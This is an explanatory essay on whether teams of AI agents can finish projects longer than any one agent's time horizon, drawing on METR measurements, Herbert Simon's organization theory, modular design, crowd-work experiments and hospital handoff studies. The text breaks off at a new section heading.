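# What Human Organizations Reveal About Scaling AI Agents to Long Tasks

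## Bounded workers and the argument from organizations

The argument from organizations holds that teams of artificial intelligence (AI) programs could finish projects that no single program could, just as companies finish projects that no employee could finish alone. No engineer could design and build an airliner single-handed, but manufacturers deliver airliners because they divide the work, pass unfinished pieces from one person to the next, write things down and check the results. On this argument, a team of AI programs could complete a project of months or years even if each program were reliable only on tasks that take a person a few hours. Forecasters commonly track AI progress by the length of task that a single AI system can complete, and this measure will understate what AI can do if many systems together can complete much longer tasks than one.

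### Agents and their working memory

The workers here are AI agents, which are language models that work towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it. To fix a fault in a website, an agent will typically open the relevant files, change a few lines, run the tests, read the error messages and try again.

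At each step, the model can consider only the text that fits in its context window, which serves as its working memory. The window holds the instructions, the files the agent has opened and the record of its earlier steps. On a long job the window fills up, and some of this text has to be removed. The software around the model, called its scaffold, supplies the tools and instructions, keeps memory files that the model can reread later, and may run several agents together.

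A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on a shared task with separate context windows. Often one agent, the orchestrator, divides and assigns the work, while subagents do their pieces and report back. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe one such system, Claude Research, which the AI company Anthropic built to answer research questions. A lead agent splits up the question and sends subagents out to search. If their reports are insufficient, it can order another round. Anthropic used its most capable model as the lead agent and a cheaper, faster one for the more numerous subagents.

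### The 50% time horizon

An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The measure comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, nearly all from software work, that take people anywhere from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script. An eight-hour task asks for a thirtyfold speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt most of the tasks, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. The researchers then ran each AI agent about eight times on every task and fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

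p(success) = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so an agent has a 50% chance of completing a task as long as its horizon. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have kept improving rapidly and that their abilities are getting harder to measure.

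A 50% success rate is a low standard for a worker. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If it is five times shorter, the curve implies that the odds of success quadruple each time the task length is cut to a fifth. An agent would then still fail about one in seventeen tasks that are a twenty-fifth as long as its 50% horizon. This failure rate is only a rough estimate, because the curve has just two parameters. METR (2026) pointed out that the curve does not fit its top and bottom ends separately, so an agent's improvement on very hard tasks can lower its estimated 80% horizon.

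Difficulty also does not rise evenly with the time a task takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that the curve was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. If so, cutting half-hour pieces of work into three-minute pieces makes them hardly any easier for an agent, whereas cutting five-hour pieces into half-hour ones helps a great deal.

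METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses two common misreadings of time horizons. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A project cut into two-hour pieces could therefore include some that this agent would never complete, however many times it tried.

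### Simon's bounded rationality

The idea that organizations exist to make up for the limits of their members is much older than AI agents. Its main source is the American social scientist Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978. Simon argued that people's rationality is bounded. They have to search for alternatives, they foresee consequences poorly, and they usually *satisfice*, which means that they stop at the first option that is good enough. Traditional economics, he wrote in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (first published in 1955, reprinted in 2010), instead postulated an "economic man" with ample knowledge of his surroundings, stable preferences and great skill in computation. According to Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), such a person would need three things that real people lack: knowledge of every available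 alternative, the ability to compute what follows from each, and one consistent scale on which to compare the results.

Simon traced the idea to a puzzle from 1934–35, when he was studying Milwaukee's public playgrounds. Two agencies ran them jointly, and their managers appeared to agree on the aims but quarrelled constantly over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook method was to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but nobody had a way to measure that. Instead, each manager judged spending by a goal drawn from his own experience. The public works manager thought of a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation manager thought of it as a place where children played under adult guidance.

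In the lecture, Simon lists several ways to make such problems manageable. Decision makers can settle for a satisfactory choice, or replace an abstract goal with a tangible subgoal whose achievement they can observe. A group can also divide a decision among specialists and coordinate them through lines of communication and authority. He concludes that modern organizations are "machinery for coping with the limits of man's abilities to comprehend and compute".

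He developed this view with the political scientist James March. March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958) discusses the division of work and communication in a chapter on the cognitive limits on rationality, and *Organizational Decisions in the Lab* (2020) credits the book with treating the division of labour as collective problem solving. Heukelom's *What Simon Says* (2006) describes the central theme of Simon's research as how people organize themselves to be more rational than an individual can be. Heukelom adds that Simon was chiefly interested in two kinds of hierarchic organization, the business firm and the computer, so the comparison between them was part of his work from early on.

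Simon later argued that a group can know or do more than its members because an organization is a system of roles. *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning* (1989) describes a role as a set of premises for decisions about where its holder should look for information, which goals count, and which techniques to use. Simon's example is an experiment with two groups of five people. One group learns to pass all messages through a leader, the other to pass them around a circle. Once both are used to the task, everyone may talk to everyone, and the experimenter swaps members between the groups one at a time until each group consists entirely of people from the other. Simon predicted that each group would keep its original pattern even after all its members had been replaced. He believed that someone had run the experiment but could not find the published results, so this remains a prediction.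 The same persistence would be desirable in a team of agents, whose members come and go far more often than employees do.

### The argument in six premises

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Employees are bounded, as AI agents are: each can attend to, know and reliably do only a small part of a long project.
2. Long projects can be divided into pieces that fit within those bounds.
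3. Enough knowledge passes from one worker to the next for the work to continue.
4. Workers catch errors faster than errors accumulate.
5. The project keeps its purpose as it passes through the levels of delegation.
6. The gain from dividing the work exceeds the cost of coordinating it.

Therefore agents with a time horizon of T can finish projects much longer than T.

Successful companies show that premises 2 to 6 can all be true of human beings at once. The conclusion needs them to be true of agents too, and premise 1 justifies that inference. The more closely agents' limits resemble those of employees, the stronger the evidence that companies provide about agents. Premises 2 to 6 also depend on one another. For example, good notes will not save a project if mistakes pile up, and checking the work is of little use when the team has lost sight of what the customer wanted.

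In casual discussion the argument is usually much shorter. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, suggested that once agents reach a certain horizon T, they could finish a project of any length, because an orchestrator could cut it into T-hour pieces. The reader guessed, weakly, that most tasks would break down into eight-hour pieces, and expected the time horizon to "just go vertical" at some point for well-specified tasks, apart from those that need a great deal of computing. The comment asserts premise 2 and takes the rest for granted. (A more careful descendant of the idea is the *decomposed time horizon*: the length of stay T at which a team of humans, each replaced after time T, would match what the AI achieves on a project.)

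Cotra (2026), a forecaster at METR, gives a fuller version in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra suspects that most software projects of many person-months are bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. If an extreme form of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would spend their working week dividing up the current goal, line workers would carry out the pieces, and all would keep records good enough that no agent had to keep track of the whole project.

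Cotra thinks that this "*probably* won't fully work". Even on projects with elaborate systems for tracking tasks, people benefit a great deal from an intuitive grasp of the larger picture. And dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that grasp to carry it out might itself take two months. This second doubt is serious because the orchestrator is an agent too. If planning the division takes longer than T, somebody has to divide the planning first, and the same argument has to be applied to that task. Cotra thinks it is not yet clear how far the approach will go, but allows that it might work surprisingly well for many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to do far more documentation and task-tracking than human teams ever do.

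The conclusion is also ambiguous. If "projects much longer than T" includes large collections of separate problems, the conclusion is true but hardly worth arguing for. The interesting claim concerns projects like the airliner, whose parts constrain one another. According to *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, large software projects are like this too, because information crosses the boundaries between their tasks. METR likewise does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

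### Are employees and agents bounded in the same way?

In its loose form, premise 1 is nearly a truism. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues define an agent broadly enough to include human beings, and count an agent as bounded if some limit on its information, design, resources or available actions keeps it from perfectly attaining its goals. Every employee and every AI agent meets that definition, and the paper gives a limited context window as an example of such a limit. The argument needs the stronger claim that the two kinds of worker are limited in similar enough ways for the same remedies to work.

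Like AI agents, people may become less reliable as tasks get longer, though many assume that a competent professional can handle a task of any length. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that there is little reason to think people reach even 50% reliability on long tasks of arbitrary difficulty. The timing data of Kwa and colleagues lend this claim some support. Their professionals succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts (95%) at tasks lasting seconds, but in only 286 of 558 attempts (51%) at the longer ones. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since the pass mark on the seven hardest research tasks was the average human score. Even so, companies evidently manage with workers who often fail at long tasks when left alone with them.

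Human workers and AI agents differ in how they learn. By Simon's account, a world-class expert holds about 50,000 familiar units of knowledge in memory and has spent at least ten years acquiring them. Ordinary employees do the same on a smaller scale every time they join a project. When METR gave outside contractors repairs to make on its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. AI agents did about as well on these repairs as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent therefore performs like a skilled newcomer. A human newcomer becomes a maintainer after some months, but the model inside an agent ordinarily stays the same from one task to the next. What the agent has worked out is kept only if it is saved in a file and loaded into a later context window. Some of what maintainers know is tacit knowledge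 that they have never written down.

People also differ from one another in ways that copies of a program do not. Simon and a colleague asked executives to read the same business case and name the company's main problem. Sales and accounting executives saw a sales problem, while manufacturing executives saw a problem of internal organization. A team of agents often consists of copies of one model, all with the same training. Even a mixture of models may add less variety than it appears to, since Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.73 between the tasks that different models could complete. Some of that correlation arises because hard tasks are hard for every model.

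| | Person | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A handful of items at once, with a large long-term memory behind them | A context window that can hold a book or more, with a hard upper limit |
| Months of learning on the job | Knowledge builds up and stays with the worker | The model usually stays fixed; only saved text carries over |
| Speed | Sets the yardstick for task length | Typically several times faster on tasks it completes, according to METR |
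| Cost of copying | Every new colleague needs hiring and training | Little beyond computing; Schneier and Sanders describe onboarding as instant |
| Variety between individuals | Wide, from different training and experience | Narrow among copies of one model |

Simon held that each role in an organization rests on the expectation that people in the surrounding roles will play theirs. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) favour borrowing from organization theory, but in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* they warn that AI agents keep to their assigned roles with limited consistency over many turns of interaction, and that standard theories of organization design do not yet account for this. Agents also differ from human workers in their incentives, which come from the reward function their designers or operators specify, whereas a firm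 can motivate its members through contracts and rewards.

Premise 1 is true, but it supports the rest of the argument less than it seems to. Companies developed around workers who are slow and expensive to replace, and who understand the project better every month they stay. The success of these companies proves that limited workers can finish very long projects. Whether agents can do so with the same methods depends on the other five premises, each of which needs evidence from agents.

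## Dividing a long project into parts

According to premise 2, a team can divide a long project into pieces that fit within one worker's limits. This is easy to do on paper, but it is harder to divide the project so that a worker can finish one piece while knowing little about the others, and so that the finished pieces fit together. Some projects are easier to divide this way than others, and someone has to find a suitable division even where one exists.

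### Near-decomposable systems

A system is near-decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts and weak between them. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrates this with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and flimsy partitions divide each room into cubicles. The cubicles start at different temperatures. After a few hours, those in the same room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at almost the same temperature.

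The general definition uses a table of numbers r_ij, each the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of temperature difference. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on opposite sides of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that share no wall. Listing the cubicles room by room puts all the large numbers in square blocks along the diagonal of the table, and no number outside the blocks exceeds some small value ε. As a result, each room behaves almost independently in the short run and depends on the others only in an aggregate way in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building.

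A worker can ignore the rest of a project for a while because its parts are independent in the short run. Since the parts depend on each other only in aggregate, a coordinator can follow each one through a brief summary instead of all its details. But the effects of even weak links between parts build up, so if workers never communicate, their work will eventually stop fitting together.

Simon compared a company's departments to these rooms because employees deal mostly with a few close colleagues. Very few imaginable systems are near-decomposable, but many in nature and society are. An economy is near-decomposable with the large exception of household consumption, which is strongly linked to most industries. Software projects often have a similar exception, such as a database that nearly every other component uses.

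Simon argued that such systems are common because complex things form much faster from stable parts, so the things built this way are the ones that have had time to appear. His explanation is a reason for caution about premise 2. If divisible projects are the ones that get finished, then the products of successful companies are a biased sample, and we can learn little from them about how many worthwhile projects nobody managed to divide.

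### The two watchmakers

Simon made the argument about speed with a parable. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make equally fine watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever a watchmaker puts down an unfinished assembly to answer, it falls apart. Tempus builds each watch as a single assembly. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, which hold together once complete, then joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and ten of the larger ones into a watch. An interruption destroys only the small assembly Hora is working on, so he prospers, while Tempus loses his shop.

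Suppose that the phone rings with probability p while a watchmaker is adding any one part. Let E(n) be the average number of parts a watchmaker has to place, counting repeats, to complete an assembly of n parts. To get k + 1 parts in place, the watchmaker first has to get k in place and then add one more. With probability p the phone rings during that last step, and the whole job starts again:

E(k + 1) = E(k) + 1 + p · E(k + 1)

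Solving for E(k + 1) gives (E(k) + 1) / (1 − p). Starting from E(0) = 0 and applying this n times gives

E(n) = ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p

At a 1% chance of interruption per part, Tempus places about 2,316,000 parts on average to finish one watch. Hora completes 111 assemblies (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself) at an average of 10.57 placements each, or about 1,174 in all. Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. At one placement a minute, day and night, Hora finishes a watch in under 20 hours and Tempus in nearly four and a half years.

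Simon put the ratio at about 4,000. His rougher calculation assumed that Hora used about five parts per attempt at a subassembly, as if the phone usually rang halfway through. But Hora completes nine attempts in ten, using all ten parts, so the average is close to ten, which halves the ratio.

The advantage also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of a call is one in a thousand per part, Tempus needs about 1,720 placements and Hora about 1,116, so Hora is only one and a half times as fast. Dividing the work helps enormously when the job is ten times as long as the average stretch between calls, but only modestly when the two are about equal. An agent likewise has little to gain from dividing a project that it could nearly finish in one go.

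The whole gain from division comes from subassemblies that survive an interruption. If Hora's completed subassemblies also fell apart at every call, Hora would have to make all 1,110 placements without a break, and would need about seven million placements per watch on average, three times as many as Tempus. In software, the nearest equivalent of a surviving subassembly is a piece of code that the team has tested, saved in a shared repository and explained well enough for others to use. A half-finished change that exists only in one agent's context window is more like Tempus's unfinished watch, because an interruption can destroy it.

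It also helps if a worker can tell that a part is right before the rest is done. Simon's example is a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. A thief who must get all ten right at once would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. An automated test can give the same kind of feedback on a piece of software, provided it detects whether the piece will work with the others.

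The parable leaves out two problems. Hora never completes a faulty subassembly, but in a real project undetected errors pass into everything built on top of them. Hora also already has a design in which ten parts make a stable unit, while a team starting a new project has to invent one.

### Dependence between parts

How much workers need to communicate depends on how their parts of the work depend on one another. The sociologist James Thompson distinguished three kinds of interdependence in *Organizations in Action* (1967).

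With *pooled* interdependence, each worker contributes to the whole without using the others' output. If ten people each translate a program's menus into a different language, common rules about style and file names are enough to coordinate them. With *sequential* interdependence, one worker's output is the next one's input, as when one person writes code to clean up sales records and another writes code to total them. These two need a plan that specifies what passes between them and when.

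With *reciprocal* interdependence, each worker's output affects the other's work. The designers of a phone app decide what data its server must supply, while the server's speed limits what the designers can put on the screen. The workers have to adjust to each other as they go, which Thompson considered the most demanding form of coordination. This is also the hardest case for an orchestrator, because it can't fully specify either piece until work on the other has begun.

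Dividing the same product differently can change the kind of interdependence between its parts. *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) shows this by comparing two ways of dividing one small program. The program takes lines of text, such as book titles, and produces every version of each line that can be made by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. It then prints all the versions in alphabetical order, so a reader can look up a title by any word in it.

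The conventional division follows a flowchart. One module reads the lines, another makes the shifted versions, others alphabetize and print them, and a controller runs the modules in order. According to Parnas, small experiments indicated that most programmers would divide the program roughly this way. But the modules all use the same tables in the computer's memory, so everyone who writes a module has to know how those tables are laid out.

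In the alternative division, each module hides a design decision from the rest. For example, only the line-storage module depends on how the text is stored in memory. When another module needs the third character of a word, it calls a function to get it. The two finished programs might be identical when they run, but programmers need to know different things to write and change them. Parnas listed five decisions that were likely to change and traced which modules each change would affect.

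| Decision that changes | Modules affected in the flowchart division | Modules affected when each hides a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input only | Input only |
| Keeping all the lines in memory | Every module | Line storage only |
| Packing four characters into each unit of memory | Every module | Line storage only |
| Making an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifting, alphabetizing and output | Shifting only |
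| Alphabetizing everything at once | Alphabetizing and output | Alphabetizing only |

The choice also affects when teams can start working separately. Teams using the flowchart division must first design the shared tables together, which is a large part of the job. Teams using the other division need to agree only on the functions' names, inputs and outputs, so they can start working separately much sooner. In Thompson's terms, they have replaced a good deal of reciprocal interdependence with a short agreement. Such an agreement also helps AI agents because it takes up little of each context window.

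The example is one small program, which a good programmer could write in a week or two. Parnas thought the second version was easier to understand, but he called this a subjective judgement. He also saw only in hindsight that he had made a mistake in his own division, even though he was an expert working with the right principle in mind. His specification for the shifting module fixed the order of the shifted lines, which no other module needed to know, and so ruled out a version that produced the lines in alphabetical order from the start.

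### The dispute over problem factorization

John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), argues that the hard part of most intellectual problems is finding a good way to divide them, and that people are generally bad at it. Alignment researchers call this division *problem factorization*. His argument was aimed mainly at HCH, an idea from another alignment researcher, Paul Christiano.

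HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Christiano imagines a man called Hugh who answers questions with the help of a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore pass a subquestion to a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Christiano proposed this as a precise way to define a person's "enlightened judgment", which an AI system might then approximate. In the version that Wentworth criticized, each person has only a short time to think. This is an extreme form of the argument from organizations, in which T is only minutes and the project can be any size.

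Wentworth called this arrangement an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to fail much as ordinary bureaucracies do. In one of his examples, a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve but little about law works with a lawyer who knows the law but not the business. He expects an owner with legal training to write a better contract than this pair, and reports seeing the same advantage in product designers who can also write code.

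An engineer who shared Wentworth's doubts described teams of about ten people that had designed complicated devices well, but only by constantly explaining things to one another. They had to do this because the best solution to a problem with a laser was sometimes a different algorithm. The engineer thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

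Ought, a research organization, tested the idea by having people solve mathematical programming puzzles in relay. Each participant worked for a few minutes, added notes to a shared document and passed it on. By Wentworth's account, which draws on a participant's recollection, people spent most of their turns catching up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually somebody would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in one turn. Another researcher had predicted trouble, but would have been considerably more optimistic about 30-minute turns. The result is therefore strong evidence against very short turns, but much weaker evidence about workers who can concentrate for hours.

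Wentworth presented the argument as a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He grants that production lines and competitive markets divide some kinds of work very well, but objects that a method meant for *every* problem fails if even one necessary subproblem can't be divided. This objection applies to HCH, which is supposed to answer any question. The argument from organizations doesn't need to cover every problem, since it would still matter a great deal if many valuable projects, though not all, could be divided into pieces of length T.

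Some of Wentworth's critics replied that economists blame many of the inefficiencies of organizations on conflicts of interest, whereas copies of one person would share the same goals. Wentworth answered that start-ups of about 20 people, in which nearly everyone wanted the same thing, still had plenty of trouble coordinating. But he accepted that designers can work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and give it to every copy, while a company has to train its employees one by one.

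The most useful reply to premise 2 is that working bureaucracies do not stick to their original division of work. Employees set aside assignments that make no sense and do something useful instead, and sensible managers let them, because the organization would otherwise stop working. If so, nobody has to find the right division at the start. That helps, because a project may look neatly divisible only to someone who already knows how it will end. But somebody then has to notice that the division is wrong and understand the neighbouring parts well enough to draw a better one. Workers who see only their own part are badly placed to do either. This problem is close to Cotra's worry that people on large projects rely on an intuitive grasp of the whole.

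### Fixed and revisable plans in crowd work

Crowd work can be used to test this reply on people. Crowd workers take on paid tasks through an online marketplace and have usually never met each other. Like AI agents, they arrive with general skills and no knowledge of the project. Most crowd work follows a workflow, a fixed sequence of small tasks specified in advance.

Fixed workflows can succeed on fairly demanding work. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired experts and linked their tasks in a set sequence with planned handoffs. These teams completed design, course-development and animation projects in about half the working time of self-managed teams. A fixed division may save a lot of effort when a planner can foresee the steps.

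The same kind of team did badly on more open-ended projects. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues report in *Flash Organizations* that they tried it first, and it kept failing because nobody could break the goals down fully in advance. Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine (2017) looked for the reasons by studying 22 workers in six crowd teams that followed workflows to build web software. The workflows helped the workers coordinate but often prevented them from changing their plans when the work called for it.

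According to *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting*, a 1cademy study note on this line of research, workers could not adopt a better solution even when they had found one, and the workflow encouraged them to think about their own step instead of the final product. Related 1cademy notes add that a worker who drops out holds up everyone further down the sequence, and that workers early in the sequence may make choices that cause problems later. These notes are second-hand summaries, but they agree with what happened in the pilots.

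Valentine and colleagues therefore built a system in which the crowd could change the plan. It arranged workers by role under team leads, with one leader or leadership team at the top, and automatically recruited workers for new roles. Any worker could copy the current plan, edit its tasks, roles or teams, and send the proposed change one level up for approval. Programmers propose changes to shared code in a similar way, through pull requests.

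Three leaders from outside the research team, none of them an expert in managing crowds, each received a budget and six weeks. A medical student set out to build an app that let ambulance crews send reports ahead to a hospital. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a web portal for planning client workshops.

All three organizations finished on time. Their leaders were satisfied with the results, as were outside reviewers, who judged whether each product met its goal and was of at least average quality. Together the organizations employed 93 crowd workers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours of work. The median task took about three hours. Hiring someone for a new role took 14 minutes on average.

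The three organizations made 566 changes to their structure, a median of four a day in each. User tests of the ambulance app showed that it did not suit the most serious cases, and the redesign added 15 tasks. The game makers treated the verses for their cards as pooled work and hired 12 poets to write them. They discovered only at the end that the verses depended on one another, because they had to sound alike and did not. They hired another poet to rework them into a consistent set. With about a week left, they also decided to add a mobile app, which required a new team and more than 50 changes.

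Leaders could revise the plan, but some workers wished they had planned more carefully and changed it less. When only small repairs remained, workers stopped updating the task list and sorted out problems directly with one another, much as Thompson's account of reciprocal interdependence would predict.

Valentine and colleagues aimed only to show that such organizations are possible, and they had no comparison group. The failed pilots suggest that the ability to revise the plan made the difference, but this evidence is weak because the pilots also differed from the later projects in other ways. Although the tasks were three hours long, workers limited to three hours might not have been able to do the same. The average worker put in about 35 hours and could learn from one task to the next, and the leaders followed their projects for the full six weeks.

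Going by the count for each organization, team leads made 68% of the changes, top leaders 22% and ordinary workers 9%. The people with a wider view of the project did most of the redividing. A team of agents would need either an agent that keeps such a view throughout the project or records good enough to rebuild it. Premise 2 is therefore more plausible as a claim about a division that somebody keeps revising than about one that an orchestrator draws up at the start.

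### AI agents that divide their own search

AI agents have divided up at least one kind of work for themselves. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents identical instructions, a separate virtual computer each and a shared forum, but did not tell them who should search where. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were valid and new. For comparison, Anthropic ran agents that could not communicate and assigned each one a section of code.

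With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. Much of this difference comes from the set-up. The coordinating agents processed 27 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models read and write), against 6.5 million for the independent agents. That alone would account for about a fourfold difference. They were also free to search anywhere, and they found about half of their vulnerabilities outside the core directories to which Anthropic had confined the independent agents.

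The coordinating agents used about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability, and the independent agents used about 310,000. The coordinating agents' figure rises to about 200,000 if we count all their tokens but only the vulnerabilities they found in the core directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on this narrower measure. The choice of model also made a large difference, since coordinating agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 vulnerabilities.

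Only 12 vulnerabilities turned up with both methods. The coordinating agents had a larger budget and searched a wider area, but they missed nine of the 21 vulnerabilities that the independent agents found. A team that wants to find as many vulnerabilities as possible has reason to use both methods.

The coordinating agents divided the work without a manager. They built their own tools, specialized in particular types of flaw, and moved to wherever they expected to find more. They were still finding new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate late in a long run. Anthropic predicts that specialization and coordination of this kind will eventually beat uncoordinated search. The experiment cannot show whether they already do, because the coordinating agents had a larger budget and the freedom to roam as well as the forum. A fairer test would give both groups the same budget and the same code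 to search, but give only one of them the forum.

Even a clear win in such a test would support premise 2 only for the work that is easiest to divide. Searching for vulnerabilities is pooled work, so an agent that overlooks a flaw does not spoil the other agents' searches. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had teams of agents build a computer game, whose parts depended on one another, and the agents had much more trouble coordinating.

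## Handoffs and written records

Premise 3 requires each worker to pass on enough knowledge for the next to continue the work. A handoff is the transfer of unfinished work, together with what the last worker knew about it. Handoff loss is the drop in reliability or quality when the next worker receives less information, or less useful information, than the last one had. Organizations limit this loss with notes, briefings and questions. These methods only work for knowledge that people can put into words, which excludes some of what an experienced worker knows.

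AI agents need to pass on knowledge in three situations. One agent may replace another partway through a task. A subagent may report to an orchestrator, which uses the report to decide what happens next but doesn't have to continue the subagent's work. And an agent may run out of room in its context window. A common remedy is compaction, which replaces the agent's long working record with a shorter summary. The same model writes the summary and reads it, but its context no longer contains anything the summary left out.

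### Handing over patients

Most of the evidence about people comes from shift work. Hospital doctors hand over their patients at every change of shift, and a misunderstanding can do serious harm. When hospitals shortened the hours of their residents (doctors in specialist training), handoffs became more frequent. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested whether a standard way of handing over patients would reduce errors. The method is named I-PASS after its five items:

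- *Illness severity.* The outgoing doctor states how sick the patient is, so that the incoming doctor knows whom to watch most closely.
- *Patient summary.* This covers why the patient came in, what has happened since, and the current assessment and plan.
- *Action list.* These are the tasks for the coming shift. If there are none, the doctor has to write that down, so that nobody wonders whether a blank is an oversight.
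- *Situation awareness and contingency plans.* The outgoing doctor describes what might go wrong and what to do about it. For a child with pneumonia, this might be the oxygen level at which to call a senior colleague.
- *Synthesis by receiver.* The incoming doctor repeats the main points, and the outgoing doctor corrects any mistakes.

A patient's chart already contains much of the summary, but it is less likely to contain the contingency plans, because these depend on what the outgoing doctor expects to happen. Similarly, an AI agent's working record lists every command the agent ran but may not include the problems it anticipated.

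The study took place on children's wards at nine teaching hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital counted errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, and then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Residents attended a two-hour workshop and a role-playing session, and senior doctors watched their handoffs and gave feedback. Research nurses looked for errors in patients' records and staff reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

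Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm to patients fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 incidents per 100 admissions. Spoken handoffs took about two and a half minutes per patient before and after, so the improvement required almost no extra time from residents.

The study compared each hospital with its own past, so something else that changed in the meantime could have caused the improvement. This is less likely because the hospitals started at different times between 2011 and 2013, and because harm that doctors could not have prevented hardly changed (3.0 incidents per 100 admissions before, 2.8 after). But the nurses who looked for errors knew which period they were in, and the two doctors initially agreed on only about 70% of incidents.

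Handoffs became more complete at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. One hospital, where errors fell from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, accounts for much of the average reduction. Without it, errors fell by about 17% overall. Each hospital introduced the whole package at once, so nobody can tell how much of the effect came from the five items rather than the accompanying training and attention.

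Better notes also do not always lead to measurably better outcomes. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) examined 705 written handoffs and found that eight of nine elements were still better 18 months after surgeons adopted I-PASS. Readmissions and urinary tract infections did not change significantly, but both depend on many things besides handoffs, so they are a less sensitive test than a direct count of errors.

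### Handing over a control room

Other high-risk workplaces rely heavily on conversation. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (2004), Patterson, Roth and colleagues looked for 21 handoff practices in field notes from NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and Toronto's ambulance dispatch centre. They found 19 in at least one setting. In all four settings, the outgoing worker normally briefed the incoming one face to face for up to 15 minutes and answered questions. The incoming worker also looked over the displays, and usually read the recent log entries before the briefing. In mission control, the two controllers then worked side by side for an hour so the outgoing one could correct misunderstandings.

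Shuttle controllers passed on their opinions along with the facts. One outgoing controller believed the crew should switch off a leaking power unit during re-entry rather than rely on it. The incoming controller could then argue for this if the question came up again. A log of instrument readings would have shown the leak but not the recommendation.

A handoff also brings in someone who may notice a mistake. During 16 shift changes in mission control, incoming controllers asked 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to detect errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" An agent that continues from its own summary gets no such second opinion, although the summary may leave out some dead ends from its earlier context.

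The two practices that Patterson and colleagues never observed were reading information back and covering topics in the same order every time, both of which are part of I-PASS. The researchers did not measure how well any practice worked, and they reused notes that observers had taken mainly for other purposes, so their findings do not show that these two practices are unnecessary. An hour of working side by side may serve the same purpose as reading information back.

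An AI agent usually has to rely on a written note because its predecessor has stopped running. In principle, agents could handle handoffs better than people do. The outgoing workers in these control rooms were mostly unreachable after they left, but a scaffold can save an agent's whole context and reopen it to answer a successor's questions.

### Ten-minute relays

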